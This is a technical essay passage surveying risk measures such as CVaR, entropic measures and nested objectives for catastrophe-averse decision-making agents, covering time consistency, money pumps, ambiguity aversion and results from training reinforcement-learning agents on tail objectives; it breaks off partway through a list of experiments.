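An agent that compares many plans will tend to choose one whose risk it has underestimated. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, and the agent simulates each plan 1,000 times. By luck, about 368 of the plans will show no catastrophe. Every distortion objective gives the catastrophe zero weight for those plans, so the agent picks whichever of them offers the largest gains. With 10,000 simulations per plan, the plan with the fewest simulated catastrophes will usually show one or two instead of the expected ten. CVaR at α = 0.01 more than makes up for an error of that size, because it multiplies the weight of the worst 1% of outcomes by 100.

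Better-calibrated estimates would not necessarily solve this. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 1% probability happen 1% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Simeone (2026) points out in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that a predictor can be calibrated even if it ignores all the evidence and always reports the overall average. Such a predictor would give every plan the same chance of catastrophe, so the agent could not use it to tell safe plans from dangerous ones.

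*Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2018) compares the perceived risk of an optimised position, calculated from the model used to choose it, with its actual risk under a slightly different true model. An investor who optimises VaR at the 5% level has no reason to avoid an enormous loss with an estimated probability of 4.9%. If the true probability is 5.1%, the VaR jumps to the full size of the loss. CVaR already gives that loss a weight of 0.98, so the same error barely changes it. In the representative problems the paper solves, CVaR is generally robust to model error and VaR generally is not.

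Their result is about small errors. As the model approaches the truth, the actual risk approaches the perceived risk. If a model omits a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000, the root mean square error in the payoff is 1,000, so by that measure the model is far from the truth.

### Coherence against robustness to data

In an earlier paper, *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) reached the opposite conclusion about VaR and CVaR by studying a different question. They kept the position fixed and changed the data. They started with 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives, with a VaR of $8.9 million at the 1% level and a CVaR of $9.3 million, and then added one scenario. If the new loss is $20 million, CVaR rises by about 12%, while VaR hardly changes. By the same arithmetic, a new loss of $1 billion would raise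 CVaR to about $108 million.

They proved that this conflict is general. They call an estimation method robust if a small change in the distribution of losses causes only a small change in its estimates. Methods that estimate a distortion measure from past data are robust only if the measure gives no weight to the most extreme cases. Coherent distortion measures always give those cases weight, so they can't be estimated robustly in this way. One robust alternative averages the VaRs at levels between, say, 0.1% and 1%, but it ignores the worst 0.1% of cases and is not coherent.

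Designers of a catastrophe-averse agent should not want this kind of robustness. A measure that barely moves when the first billion-dollar loss appears in the data discards the most important observation. The test is also very strict, since even the mean fails it. *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* (2012) treats robustness as a matter of degree and ranks the mean as at least as robust as any other convex measure that depends only on the distribution of losses.

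Cont and colleagues' example still shows how much an estimate made before a disaster can understate risk. The CVaR calculated from the first 1,000 scenarios was about a twelfth of what it would be after a billion-dollar loss, and nobody could have detected the difference from those scenarios alone.

More data would eventually correct that error, but not the error of assuming a distribution with the wrong shape. Suppose an analyst assumes that payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean zero. At the 1% level, her CVaR estimate is always 2.665 times the standard deviation, whatever the real distribution looks like. If an action loses 1,000,000 with probability 1% and otherwise breaks even, she will estimate a standard deviation of about 100,000 and a CVaR loss of about 267,000. The true CVaR loss is 1,000,000, and more observations would only make her more confident in the wrong figure.

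Cont and colleagues suggest that the conflict is a reason to abandon measures that depend only on the distribution of a portfolio's losses. Such measures also ignore what else is going wrong when the losses occur, which matters for risks to the whole financial system. Several exchanges already set margin deposits with a method that doesn't depend only on that distribution.

### A known 1% and a guessed 1%

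Distortion measures are law invariant, so they ignore how good the evidence for a payoff's distribution is. Suppose one machine has failed 100 times in 10,000 runs. Another is new, and its engineers think there is a 1% chance that a design flaw will make it fail every time and a 99% chance that it will never fail. Each machine has a 1% chance of failing on its next run, so a distortion agent treats the two alike.

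For a single run this may be reasonable. The difference shows up when the agent uses a machine repeatedly, because the first machine will fail about ten times in 1,000 runs and the second will fail either never or always. A law-invariant measure can distinguish the two if the agent scores all the runs together. In the worst 5% of cases, the first machine fails about 17 times on average and the second 200 times. An agent can't distinguish them this way if it scores each run separately or faces a catastrophe that can happen only once.

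An agent can tell the two machines apart even for a single run if it applies CVaR only across models, as Queeney and Benosman do with their distortion. If a failure scores −100, the tested machine scores −1. The new machine scores −20 at α = 0.05, because a fifth of the worst 5% of models contain the flaw.

Queeney and Benosman proved that this method is equivalent to planning for the worst reweighting of the models. They created the alternative models by making each movement observed in training up to 20% larger or smaller, and tested the agents on five simulated control tasks in altered environments. The agents stayed within their safety budget in 80% of the tests, against 51% for a standard safe-learning method. Agents that used a plain average over the models did so in 74%, so most of the improvement came from using several models and six points came from the distortion.

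Queeney and Benosman acknowledge that the protection depends on which models the designer includes. Stretching the movements seen in training will not produce new kinds of accident. The agent is also risk-neutral about known probabilities, so it would accept a well-established 1% risk of catastrophe for the same gain as an agent that maximises expected payoff.

Distorting over models also makes planning harder. The usual method, dynamic programming, calculates the value of each situation from the values of the situations that may follow it. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) shows which risk measures over models allow this. Among law-invariant measures that never score a better payoff lower, only the worst case and the best case work in general if the agent faces one fixed but unknown model. If the environment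 draws a new model at every step, the mean works too. CVaR works in neither case.

One reason is that past events carry information about a fixed model. In Benyamine and colleagues' example, a process pays 1 at each step and then continues with an unknown probability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each payment counts half as much as the one before. The average value of the process is 1.386, but the step-by-step calculation gives 1.347 because it leaves out the fact that a process that has already lasted several steps probably has a high chance of continuing. Designers can still optimise CVaR over models by other means, such as giving the agent extra memory.

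### Ambiguity aversion

Economists call a dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion, and they usually model it without distorting probabilities. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) give the agent a set of probability distributions. The agent scores each action by its expected utility under whichever distribution in the set is worst for that action, and chooses the action with the highest score. Yaari replaced expected utility's condition that mixing two options with the same third one doesn't change which is preferred. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this condition, but only when the third option has a certain outcome. Together with their other axioms, this implies that the agent's preferences determine a unique convex set of distributions.

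CVaR is a special case of maxmin expected utility, with linear utility and a set of distributions fixed by a single distribution and the number α. In general, maxmin expected utility lets the set reflect the evidence. Suppose a failure costs 1,000,000, the tested machine fails 1% of the time, and the evidence on a new machine is compatible with any chance of failure from 0.01% to 10%. A maxmin agent with linear utility would require a gain above 10,101 to use the tested machine and above 111,111 to use the new one. A CVaR agent at α = 0.05 with a best guess of 1% for both would require a gain above 250,000 to use either.

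The designer now has to choose the set of distributions, and the most pessimistic distribution in it determines the agent's choice. If someone adds a distribution in which the new machine fails half the time, the agent requires the gain from success to exceed the loss from failure. With linear utility, the rule is still positively homogeneous.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs maxmin with a stricter standard, under which one option is better than another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. Suppose the new machine offers a gain of 50,000. Its expected payoff ranges from about +49,900 to −55,000 across the set, so the stricter standard ranks neither the machine nor doing nothing above the other, while maxmin rejects the machine. A designer could have the agent consult a person whenever maxmin ranks two options and the stricter standard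 does not.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine a worst-case rule with a human or other trusted mentor to avoid disasters that nobody has described in advance. Their idealised agent starts by giving some probability to every model in a very large class of world models, and updates these probabilities as it learns. At each step it selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. It sometimes lets the mentor act instead, especially when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when its own worst-case expected reward is zero.

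The agent's caution comes from models that predict disaster. For any event E that has never happened, the class contains a model that matches the real world until E occurs and then gives zero reward forever. The agent's experience is no evidence against this model, which has matched the real world so far. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most (1−β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially assigns to that model. This holds even if the designers cannot define E, provided a computer could detect it within certain limits on time and memory.

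Much of this protection comes from the agent giving some probability to every model in the class, which avoids the zero probabilities that make a distortion objective fail. An agent that applied CVaR across the same models would also reject the plan if α were no larger than the probability it currently gives the disaster model.

Either way, the pessimism has to be extreme. If w is one in a billion and the designer wants at most a 1% chance of failure, β must be within one part in 100 billion of 1. A long initial period under the mentor's control can relax this requirement by strengthening the agent's belief in the right models.

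In the long run, Cohen and Hutter's agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. If the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and one action yields twice the reward, the agent learns to favour the better one. But the theorem applies to unprecedented events of every kind, so the agent's caution could stop it from trying a new sort of cure as well as from causing a new sort of disaster. The guarantee also requires that the agent's class of models includes the true world and that the mentor can be trusted not to cause the disaster. The agent is a mathematical ideal that designers could compute only for very simple classes of models.

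## Sequences of decisions

So far the agent has made one choice, but a working agent makes thousands, and each one affects which risks it still faces. An agent that maximises its average payoff gets the same average whether it scores the whole sequence at once or works backwards step by step. With any distortion other than the mean and the worst case, the two methods can give different answers, so the designer has to choose between them. A static objective scores the total payoff once, from the starting point. A nested objective scores what follows each step and counts that score as part of the previous step's payoff.

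### A plan refused at the start and accepted in every state

Majumdar and Pavone show the conflict with a small tree of possible futures, based on one by Artzner and colleagues. They use CVaR at α = 2/3, which is the average of the worst two thirds of cases. The robot has one plan, which it counts as acceptable if its value is at least 0. The plan is unacceptable when evaluated at the start but acceptable when evaluated in either state that the first step can lead to. In the following example, which has the same pattern, a fair coin decides whether the robot reaches state A or state B, and each state then has three equally likely payoffs.

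| Viewpoint | Possible payoffs | CVaR, α=2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| In state A | −9, 11, 11 | 1 |
| In state B | −19, 21, 21 | 1 |
| At the start | all six | −1.5 |

At the start, the worst four of the six cases are the loss in B and every case in A. The tail therefore excludes the gains in B, which make up for the loss once the robot is in B. A robot with this objective would give up 1 now to stop anyone from offering it the plan later, although it would accept the offer in either state.

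An objective is time consistent if a plan that is worth at least as much as another in every state that could come next is also worth at least as much now, provided the two give the same reward until then. The robot's objective is not time consistent, because it reverses its ranking of the plan and doing nothing, which is worth 0 throughout.

### Keeping to the original plan

The agent can avoid reversals by making a plan at the start and carrying it out whatever it would prefer later. An example in Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, shows how much this can matter. At each of two steps, the agent either loses 5 for certain or takes a gamble that gains 100 with 90% probability and loses 10 otherwise. At α = 0.1 one gamble alone is worth −10, so the agent prefers to lose 5. But both gambles lose together in only 1% of cases. The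 worst tenth of the total consists of that 1%, with a loss of 20, and another 9% with a gain of 90, so taking both is worth 79. (Zhou and colleagues print 7.9, which is the sum before dividing by 0.1.)

Philosophers distinguish three kinds of agent by how they treat their own future choices, and each gets a different result here. A naive agent plans to take both gambles, but it takes the first, then reconsiders and refuses the second. Judged from the start, that course is worth −15, the lowest value of all. A sophisticated agent foresees its change of mind, so it refuses both gambles and gets −10. Only a resolute agent, which sticks to its plan, gets 79.

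Sticking to a static plan is a problem for avoiding catastrophes. Suppose an accident with a 5% probability would cause a loss of 10 million. At α = 0.05, the accident makes up the whole tail and, like the background risk in the earlier example, makes the agent risk-neutral about smaller independent gambles. Under a static plan, the agent stays risk-neutral about them even after the accident has happened. If the accident does not happen, the plan gives no weight to any loss that leaves the agent better off than the accident would have, so the agent could risk losing 9 million for no gain. A static plan therefore violates Majumdar and Pavone's principle that a robot's decisions should not depend on scenarios it knows can no longer occur.

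A static plan is also hard to compute, because the best action can depend on everything that has happened so far. One approach replaces this history with a running risk level, which starts at α and rises in branches that contribute more than their share to the tail. The agent chooses its action from its current situation and this level. Chow and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2015, but Hau and colleagues later found a small example in which it picks the wrong plan.

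*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains the failure. In that problem, α is 0.5, two branches are equally likely, and the agent has three actions in one of them. The method's policy takes action 1 there if the running level is above 0.5 and action 2 otherwise. The calculation settles on a level of 0.5 in both branches and scores the policy as the average of the two. But the worst half of cases lies entirely in the branch with the choice, where the payoff is lower. Putting all the weight on that branch would raise its level to 1, and the policy would then switch to action 1, so the calculation never examines the true worst case. Godbout and Durand prove that such errors always make a policy look safer than it is.

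They also prove that no single policy of this form is optimal at every level of caution. Whether the agent starts at a level of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, its running level is 0.5 when it reaches the branch with the choice, but the best action there is 2, 3 or 1 respectively. A designer who wants to adjust an agent's caution after training may therefore have to train a separate agent for each level.

### Scoring every step

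Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting for tasks with many steps. The agent applies the risk measure to the payoff of the last step, adds the result to the payoff of the step before, applies the measure again, and continues back to the start. This guarantees time consistency, but they acknowledge that the final number is harder to interpret than the CVaR of the total payoff.

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe. At α = 0.05, the nested objective gives catastrophe a weight of 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 at each step, so its weight over the whole task is 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183. The true probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.00996. The static objective multiplies this by 20 to get 0.199, so the two objectives give catastrophe nearly the same weight.

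Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail one after another, each independently with a 10% probability, and α is 0.2. The true probability of the catastrophe is 0.1³ = 0.001. Static CVaR, which the agent applies once to the whole sequence, gives it a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. This is 5 times the true probability, the most that a single application can multiply any probability by at this α. Nested CVaR, which the agent applies at each step, gives each failure a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so the catastrophe has a weight of 0.5³ = 0.125, or 125 times its true probability.

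| Catastrophe | True probability | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR | Static square root | Nested square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad step in ten, 0.1% each (α=0.05) | 0.00996 | 0.199 | 0.183 | 0.100 | 0.275 |
| Three 10% failures in a row (α=0.2) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

Lower values of α make the second case worse. At α = 0.05, any failure with a 10% probability has a weight of 1, so a nested agent treats the triple failure as certain. It would see no benefit in having four safeguards, or even ten, although all ten would fail together only once in ten billion times. Engineers protect dangerous plants with several independent barriers, and an agent with this objective would have no reason to install any of them.

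The square root has the opposite weakness. If a catastrophe requires every step to fail, applying the square root at each step gives the same weight as applying it once, because the square root of a product is the product of the square roots. But if one bad step is enough, the nested weight grows as the same risk is divided into more steps. A 1% risk spread over 10,000 steps is about a one-in-a-million chance at each step. The square root raises that to 0.001, which gives the catastrophe a nested weight of more than 0.9999. An agent that re-evaluated its situation every few seconds would therefore be far more averse to the same day's work than one that did so every hour.

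### Why only the entropic measures agree with themselves

Those two cases show that no distortion objective between the mean and the worst case can be both static and time consistent. If a catastrophe needs two failures in a row, with probabilities p and q, the nested weight is g(p)g(q) and the static weight is g(pq). A concave g makes these equal for every p and q only if it is a power, g(p) = p^r, with r from 0 to 1. If one bad step is enough to cause the catastrophe, any r strictly between 0 and 1 fails as the square root did, because dividing the same risk among more steps pushes the nested weight towards 1. This leaves only r = 1, the mean, and r = 0, the worst case.

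Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved a much more general theorem. They consider a family of risk measures, one for each step, that are monotone and translation invariant and give a payoff of zero a risk of zero. They add three conditions:

- Law invariance: the risk at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the final payoff.
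- Time consistency: replacing the final payoff with the value it will have at some later step does not change its risk at the start.
- Relevance: a gamble that may lose a fixed amount and can never gain anything has a positive risk.

If payoffs are bounded and every step brings new randomness fine enough to produce any distribution, the value of a payoff X must be the entropic one, −(1/a) ln E[exp(−aX)], with the same a at every step. The limit a = 0 gives the mean, a = ∞ gives the worst case, and a negative a describes an agent that likes risk.

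The mean and the worst case are the only entropic risk measures that are positively homogeneous. Majumdar and Pavone include positive homogeneity in their six axioms, so a designer who accepts the axioms and also wants a static objective to be time consistent must choose between the two rules they set out to improve on.

Translation invariance singles out the exponential curve. In a companion theorem, Kupper and Schachermayer drop this condition, strengthen the others slightly, and obtain expected utility with any continuous, increasing utility function. The entropic form does not guarantee time consistency if the agent's caution changes. The survey *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) lets the caution parameter *a* depend on time and on what the agent has learned, and finds time consistency when *a* stays constant.

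Nested CVaR can be time consistent without being entropic because it is not law invariant. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that the theorem already holds with two steps, then weakens law invariance so that the risk may depend on when the agent learns about the payoff as well as on the payoff's distribution. Given relevance and a continuity condition, the time-consistent measures that satisfy this weaker condition are exactly those that apply a law-invariant measure at each step, working backwards. These include every nested distortion objective with a concave g.

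Whether this is acceptable depends on what the agent can do with early news. A trader who learns halfway through that a position is failing can sell it, so the timing of the news affects the risk. In the example with three safeguards, the agent can do nothing between failures, yet the catastrophe has a weight of 0.125 if the safeguards fail in sequence and 0.005 if they fail at the same moment. It is hard to see why an agent should give the same disaster 25 times more weight because it learns of the failures one at a time.

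Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*. They prove that, over a fixed number of steps without discounting, the mean and exponential utility are the only continuous objectives that dynamic programming can optimise exactly. Any such objective must satisfy expected utility's condition on mixtures, which Yaari replaced, because the agent's choice in one situation has to be right whatever it would do in the others. Adding the same sure amount to two options must also not reverse their ranking, because the choice has to be right whatever the agent has already earned. CVaR violates the condition on mixtures, though it satisfies the one on sure amounts.

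Keeping track of the whole distribution of future payoffs at every state does not help, even in principle. An agent can still optimise a static CVaR if it includes its running total of payoffs in its state, but Marthe and colleagues report that this takes much more computation. If later payoffs are discounted, an agent using exponential utility must change its degree of risk aversion from step to step, so its policy can no longer stay the same over time.

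### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent accepts, that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) presents one for agents with Allais preferences, which distortion risk measures can produce. It works even on agents that foresee all their later choices, and it can be adapted to agents that use CVaR at α = 0.05.

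This example again uses the bet that loses 100 with 1% probability and otherwise gains 20. The agent starts with a package whose payoff depends on a coin toss and then on a further draw.

| Coin | In 10% of cases | In 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | the bet | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 1,000 |

After the toss and before the draw, a trader offers to remove the bet if the coin landed heads, or to put the bet in place of the 0 if it landed tails. The fee is 1 either way. On heads the package is worth −2 with the bet and 0 without it, so the agent pays to remove it. On tails the worst 5% of cases all lie in the 10% column. The package is worth 17.6 with the bet and 0 without it, so the agent pays to add it. After these trades the agent has a 5% chance of facing the bet, a 45% chance of 1,000 and a 50% chance of 0. These are the same chances it had at the outset, but it is now 1 poorer.

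Before the toss, the trader also offers to cancel all later trades for a fee of 0.5. At that point, the original package is worth −1, and the same package with the later trades is worth −2. A sophisticated agent knows that it will trade if it can, so it limits its loss by accepting the offer and ends up at −1.5. It has paid 0.5 for a package it already owned, and it is worse off in every case than if it had refused to trade.

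A resolute agent escapes the money pump by deciding at the start to refuse every trade and keeping to that plan. It must reject a premise that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. An online post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that this premise assumes that agents have no memory. That is a slight overstatement, because the premise allows an agent to remember its plan and implies only that the plan alone gives it no reason to act.

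Gustafsson defends the premise by asking how a resolute agent would keep to its plan. If it acts against its own preference at the moment of choice, it is irrational. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it concedes that the original ones were at fault. If it binds itself so that it cannot deviate, it uses an option that was missing from the original problem, and the trader could attach a cost to it. And if it cares about the plan for its own sake, it gives weight to possibilities that are already gone, much as people do when they honour sunk costs.

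These objections have less force against an artificial agent than against a person. A designer can choose a complete policy before the agent meets any trader and have the agent carry it out, so the agent loses nothing by being bound when the offers come. Whether the agent is then rational by Gustafsson's standard may not matter to the designer. The practical difficulties of a static plan remain, including that it gives no weight to large losses once a worse accident has not happened, and the policy would have to cover situations that nobody foresaw.

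A nested agent avoids this pump in a different way. It looks at the worst 5% of coin tosses, which are all heads, and scores the package at −2 without the later trades and −1 with them, so it refuses to pay 0.5 to cancel the trades. But it is willing to pay 1 to exchange one package for another with the same probability of every payoff.

### Many copies of the same gamble

An agent that refuses one favourable gamble may accept a large number of independent ones taken together. The philosophers Johanna Thoma, Hayden Wilkinson and Orri Stefánsson have examined a long-run argument based on this fact. If an agent faces many gambles over its lifetime, caution about the total has little effect on its choices, so a cautious theory gives nearly the same advice as a risk-neutral one.

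For CVaR, the argument follows from a bound in Marthe and colleagues. If two distributions differ by some average distance between their quantiles, their CVaRs differ by at most that distance divided by α. The average payoff of n independent copies of a gamble with mean μ and standard deviation σ is typically within σ/√n of μ. By positive homogeneity, the CVaR of the total divided by n equals the CVaR of this average, so

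|CVaR(total)/n − μ| ≤ σ/(α√n),

which shrinks to zero as n grows. The bet from the money pump has a mean of 18.8. At α = 0.05 its value per copy changes as follows.

| Independent copies | CVaR per copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | −4 |
| 5 | −4 |
| 10 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 | 18.0 |

The agent refuses six copies but accepts seven. With five or fewer copies, spreading the risk doesn't help, because the chance of any loss is still below 5%.

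This is sensible for small bets, but the same arithmetic applies to catastrophes. Suppose each action has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 and otherwise gains 150. A single action has a CVaR of about −1,850, so the agent refuses it. A million independent actions cause 100 catastrophes on average and about 121 in the worst 5% of cases, which gives a CVaR of about 29 per action. A static agent that expects to face a million such choices would therefore plan to accept them all, knowing that it will probably cause about 100 catastrophes. It refuses one such risk but accepts a million because it values outcomes linearly, so enough small gains can offset any number of catastrophes.

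The argument fails if a catastrophe ends the sequence, because later gains cannot then make up for the loss of 1,000,000. Any plan of more than about 500 such actions then has at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, so its CVaR is about −960,000 and the agent refuses it. An existential catastrophe, or the permanent loss of control over an AI system, would end the sequence in this way. The argument also fails if the risks share a cause, because a CVaR agent judges any number of copies of an action that fail together the same way it judges one.

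It fails in a third way if the agent does not judge its choices together. A sophisticated agent knows that it will refuse the last copy of the bet, since one copy is worth −4 whatever has happened before. It therefore also treats the second-last copy as a single bet and refuses it, and so on back to the first. A nested agent also refuses, because it adds up the values of the steps and scores a thousand copies at −4,000, although the total is almost certain to be a gain of more than 15,000.

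An entropic agent's risks add when gambles are independent, as Kupper and Schachermayer point out, so it makes the same decision about one gamble as about a thousand independent copies of it. With CVaR, the designer has to decide which way the agent will err. If it evaluates its whole lifetime at once, its caution fades over repeated independent risks, including risks of catastrophes it would survive. If it evaluates each step separately, it stays cautious about catastrophes but keeps refusing small bets that together would almost certainly make it better off.

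## What agents trained on tail objectives have done

Training an agent to pursue a tail objective can fail even when the objective is sound. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning in simulated tasks such as mazes, driving and trading. In the most common method, the agent attempts the task in batches, and after each batch a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high payoffs more likely. To train on CVaR at α = 0.05, the algorithm learns only from the worst 5% of attempts in each batch.

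### Blindness to success

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) showed in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this method can stop an agent from learning at all. In their Guarded Maze, the agent gains 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point for each step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of attempts and, when present, takes 32 points on average. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, less than the agent would lose from the extra steps on the long route, so an agent that maximises its average score should take the short one. But in the worst 5% of trips along the short route, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so a CVaR agent should take the long one.

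Standard CVaR training produced an agent that took neither route. Its actions were partly random during training, and at one stage it reached the target by the long route in up to half the attempts in a batch. None of those attempts was among the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them. The agent did learn to avoid the guard. After that, in the worst attempts it wandered until it had lost all 32 points, so they all had the same payoff.

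That stopped the learning completely. An attempt in the worst 5% changes the agent's behaviour in proportion to R − q, where R is its payoff and q is the highest payoff in that group. Other attempts have no effect. If every attempt in the worst 5% has a payoff of exactly q, the agent's behaviour doesn't change at all. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success.

They also proved that an agent is unlikely to escape by luck. Suppose the worst fraction β of attempts all have the same payoff, with β larger than α. If each batch contains N attempts, the probability that learning resumes within n batches is at most

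n × exp(−2N(β−α)²).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 attempts per batch, the chance of escape is below one in ten million, even over a million batches. Escape requires at least 95% of the attempts in a batch to beat the common payoff, and on average only 75% do. Larger batches make escape less likely.

This results from the flat part of CVaR's distortion function. While the chance of a catastrophe stays above α, reducing it slightly does not improve the agent's score, so an algorithm that learns in small steps gets no signal to reduce it. A designer creates this situation by scoring every catastrophe as the same large loss and starting with an agent that causes one in more than a fraction α of its attempts.

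Greenberg and colleagues' remedy has two parts. Training starts at α = 1, the plain mean, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training, so the algorithm learns from successful attempts early on. A sampler also learns which conditions go with bad results and produces them more often, for example by making the guard more common and more expensive, and the algorithm reweights the results to correct for this. In the maze, both parts were necessary. With the sampler alone, the algorithm still overlooked successful attempts. With the gradual schedule alone, the agent settled on the short route while α was high and had stopped trying the long one by the time α fell. With both, it learned the long route.

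### Rarer collisions and milder overloads

The same team tested the remedy on two tasks with rarer dangers, both at α = 0.01. In a driving game, the agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds. That car chooses a new action every 1.5 seconds and has a 0.2% chance of braking hard each time, so about 4% of drives include an emergency stop. The agent trained with the remedy had a 28% lower tail cost than the baselines. It kept a greater distance and avoided the rare collisions that occurred with the agent trained on the mean. Standard CVaR training did worse than training on the mean, even when judged by CVaR.

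In the other task, the agent decides how many computer servers to run for an hour. Its costs are for the servers and for the time users wait. A surge suddenly doubles the rate of requests about once every 72 hours. Costs in the table are scaled so that those of the agent trained on the mean equal 100.

| Training | Servers normally running | Tail cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 100 | 100 |
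| Standard CVaR | 8 | about 67 | about 160 |
| CVaR with the remedy | 5 | 56 | 107 |

The agent cannot prevent surges, so they were as frequent as before, but they cost less. In the last two rows, the agent given standard CVaR training ran eight servers all the time and raised the average cost by about 60%, whereas the agent trained better on the same objective raised it by 7% and had a lower tail cost. Much of the increase in average cost that appears to come from a tail objective can therefore come from poor training.

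The remedy requires control over the training conditions. Someone had to specify that the sampler could vary how often emergency stops or surges occurred. It cannot produce more of a danger that the designers left out of the simulator.

### Giving the average some weight

A simpler protection against blindness is to keep some weight on every outcome. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, developed a training method for static spectral measures, including mixtures of CVaR and the mean. It relies on a formula that expresses a spectral measure as the expected value of a concave function h of the total payoff, for a suitably chosen h. The algorithm fixes h, trains the agent to maximise the expected value of h, redraws h from the agent's new distribution of payoffs, and repeats. For CVaR, h rises with slope 1/α up to the quantile at the edge of the tail and is flat above it. (The formula applies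 only to measures with bounded weights, which leaves out the square-root distortion.)

At each stage of training, then, the agent maximises expected utility, but the bend in its utility curve moves with its own payoffs. If every payoff were multiplied by 1,000, the bend would move out by the same factor and the agent would behave as before. A utility curve with constant absolute risk aversion stays fixed when payoffs are scaled, so an agent with that curve can change its choices as the stakes change, unlike an agent trained on CVaR.

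Moghimi and Ku tried several objectives, each with a variant of the same algorithm, on a simulated trading task and a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft in wind. The figures are averages over repeated training runs.

| Trained on | Trading: average | Trading: worst 20% | Landing: average | Landing: worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.43 | −1.36 | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| Half mean, half CVaR at α=0.2 | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |
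| CVaR, α=0.5 | 0.78 | −0.44 | 23.3 | −12.3 |
| CVaR, α=0.2 | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |

In trading, training on CVaR at α = 0.2 instead of the mean cut the tail loss by 85%, as intended, but also cut the average profit by 61%. The mixture fell in between. In the landing game, the agents trained on CVaR alone had worse tails than the agent trained on the mean, which Moghimi and Ku attribute partly to blindness to success. The mixture did best on both measures, but results varied so much between training runs that the ranking is uncertain.

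In July 2025 Moghimi and Ku extended the approach to harder tasks and to agents that learn only from recorded data. The objective was again a mixture of the mean and CVaR. In the table, a random agent scores 0 and an expert agent scores 100. Each row compares one learning algorithm with and without the tail objective. The tail is the worst 10% of cases for HIV treatment and the worst 20% for the other tasks.

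| Task | Average, without → with | Tail, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, recorded data | 100.0 → 84.5 | 0.8 → 30.7 |
| HIV treatment, recorded data | 71.8 → 76.0 | 37.3 → 43.7 |
| Running robot, live practice | 82.2 → 97.7 | 76.4 → 93.3 |
| Walking robot, recorded data | 86.3 → 88.7 | 69.8 → 81.9 |
| Hopping robot, recorded data | 68.3 → 54.2 | 56.6 → 43.4 |

The investing agent divided its money between US shares, gold and cash, and was scored on the last fifth of twenty years of prices, which it had not seen in training. It gave up about 15% of its average score, and its largest fall from a peak shrank from 24% to 15%. The agent lost less in market crashes but did not make them rarer. The row shows a mixture with 20% of the weight on the mean. Pure CVaR gave a slightly better tail score, but its results varied enormously between runs and its largest fall was still 24%.

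In the HIV, running and walking tasks, the tail objective raised the average as well, so ordinary training must have fallen short of the highest possible average. The tail objective helped the search for better behaviour in these tasks, but an agent that already maximised its average could still lose some of it by becoming more cautious. In the hopping task, the tail objective worsened both the average and the tail result. Moghimi and Ku suggest that estimates of the lowest quantiles are noisy because few samples fall there, a problem that grows as α shrinks.

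Moghimi and Ku also tested an existing algorithm that reapplies the mixture at every step in some of these tasks. In live practice with the hopping robot, it scored 54 on average, against 62 for the same algorithm without any tail objective. They suspect that repeated caution over a long task made the agent too conservative.

### Learning from quantiles

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, found a way to use the attempts that are usually discarded without changing the objective. CVaR at level α is the average of the VaRs at every level below α. Their algorithm computes part of each update from the worst attempts, as usual, and part from those VaRs, which it can estimate step by step from all the attempts. During an attempt, it calculates from the rewards so far which quantile the agent is on course for, and evaluates the next action by that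 quantile. Luo and Delage have not proved that the quantile part settles on the right behaviour when it starts from arbitrary estimates.

The experiments covered three tasks, with ten training runs each and batches of only 20 attempts. At α = 0.1, standard CVaR training learns from just two of those 20.

- In a maze, the short route crosses a square with a random reward whose standard deviation is 30, while reaching the goal is worth 10. Standard CVaR training failed to learn a sensible route. Luo and Delage's agents quickly and reliably took the long one.
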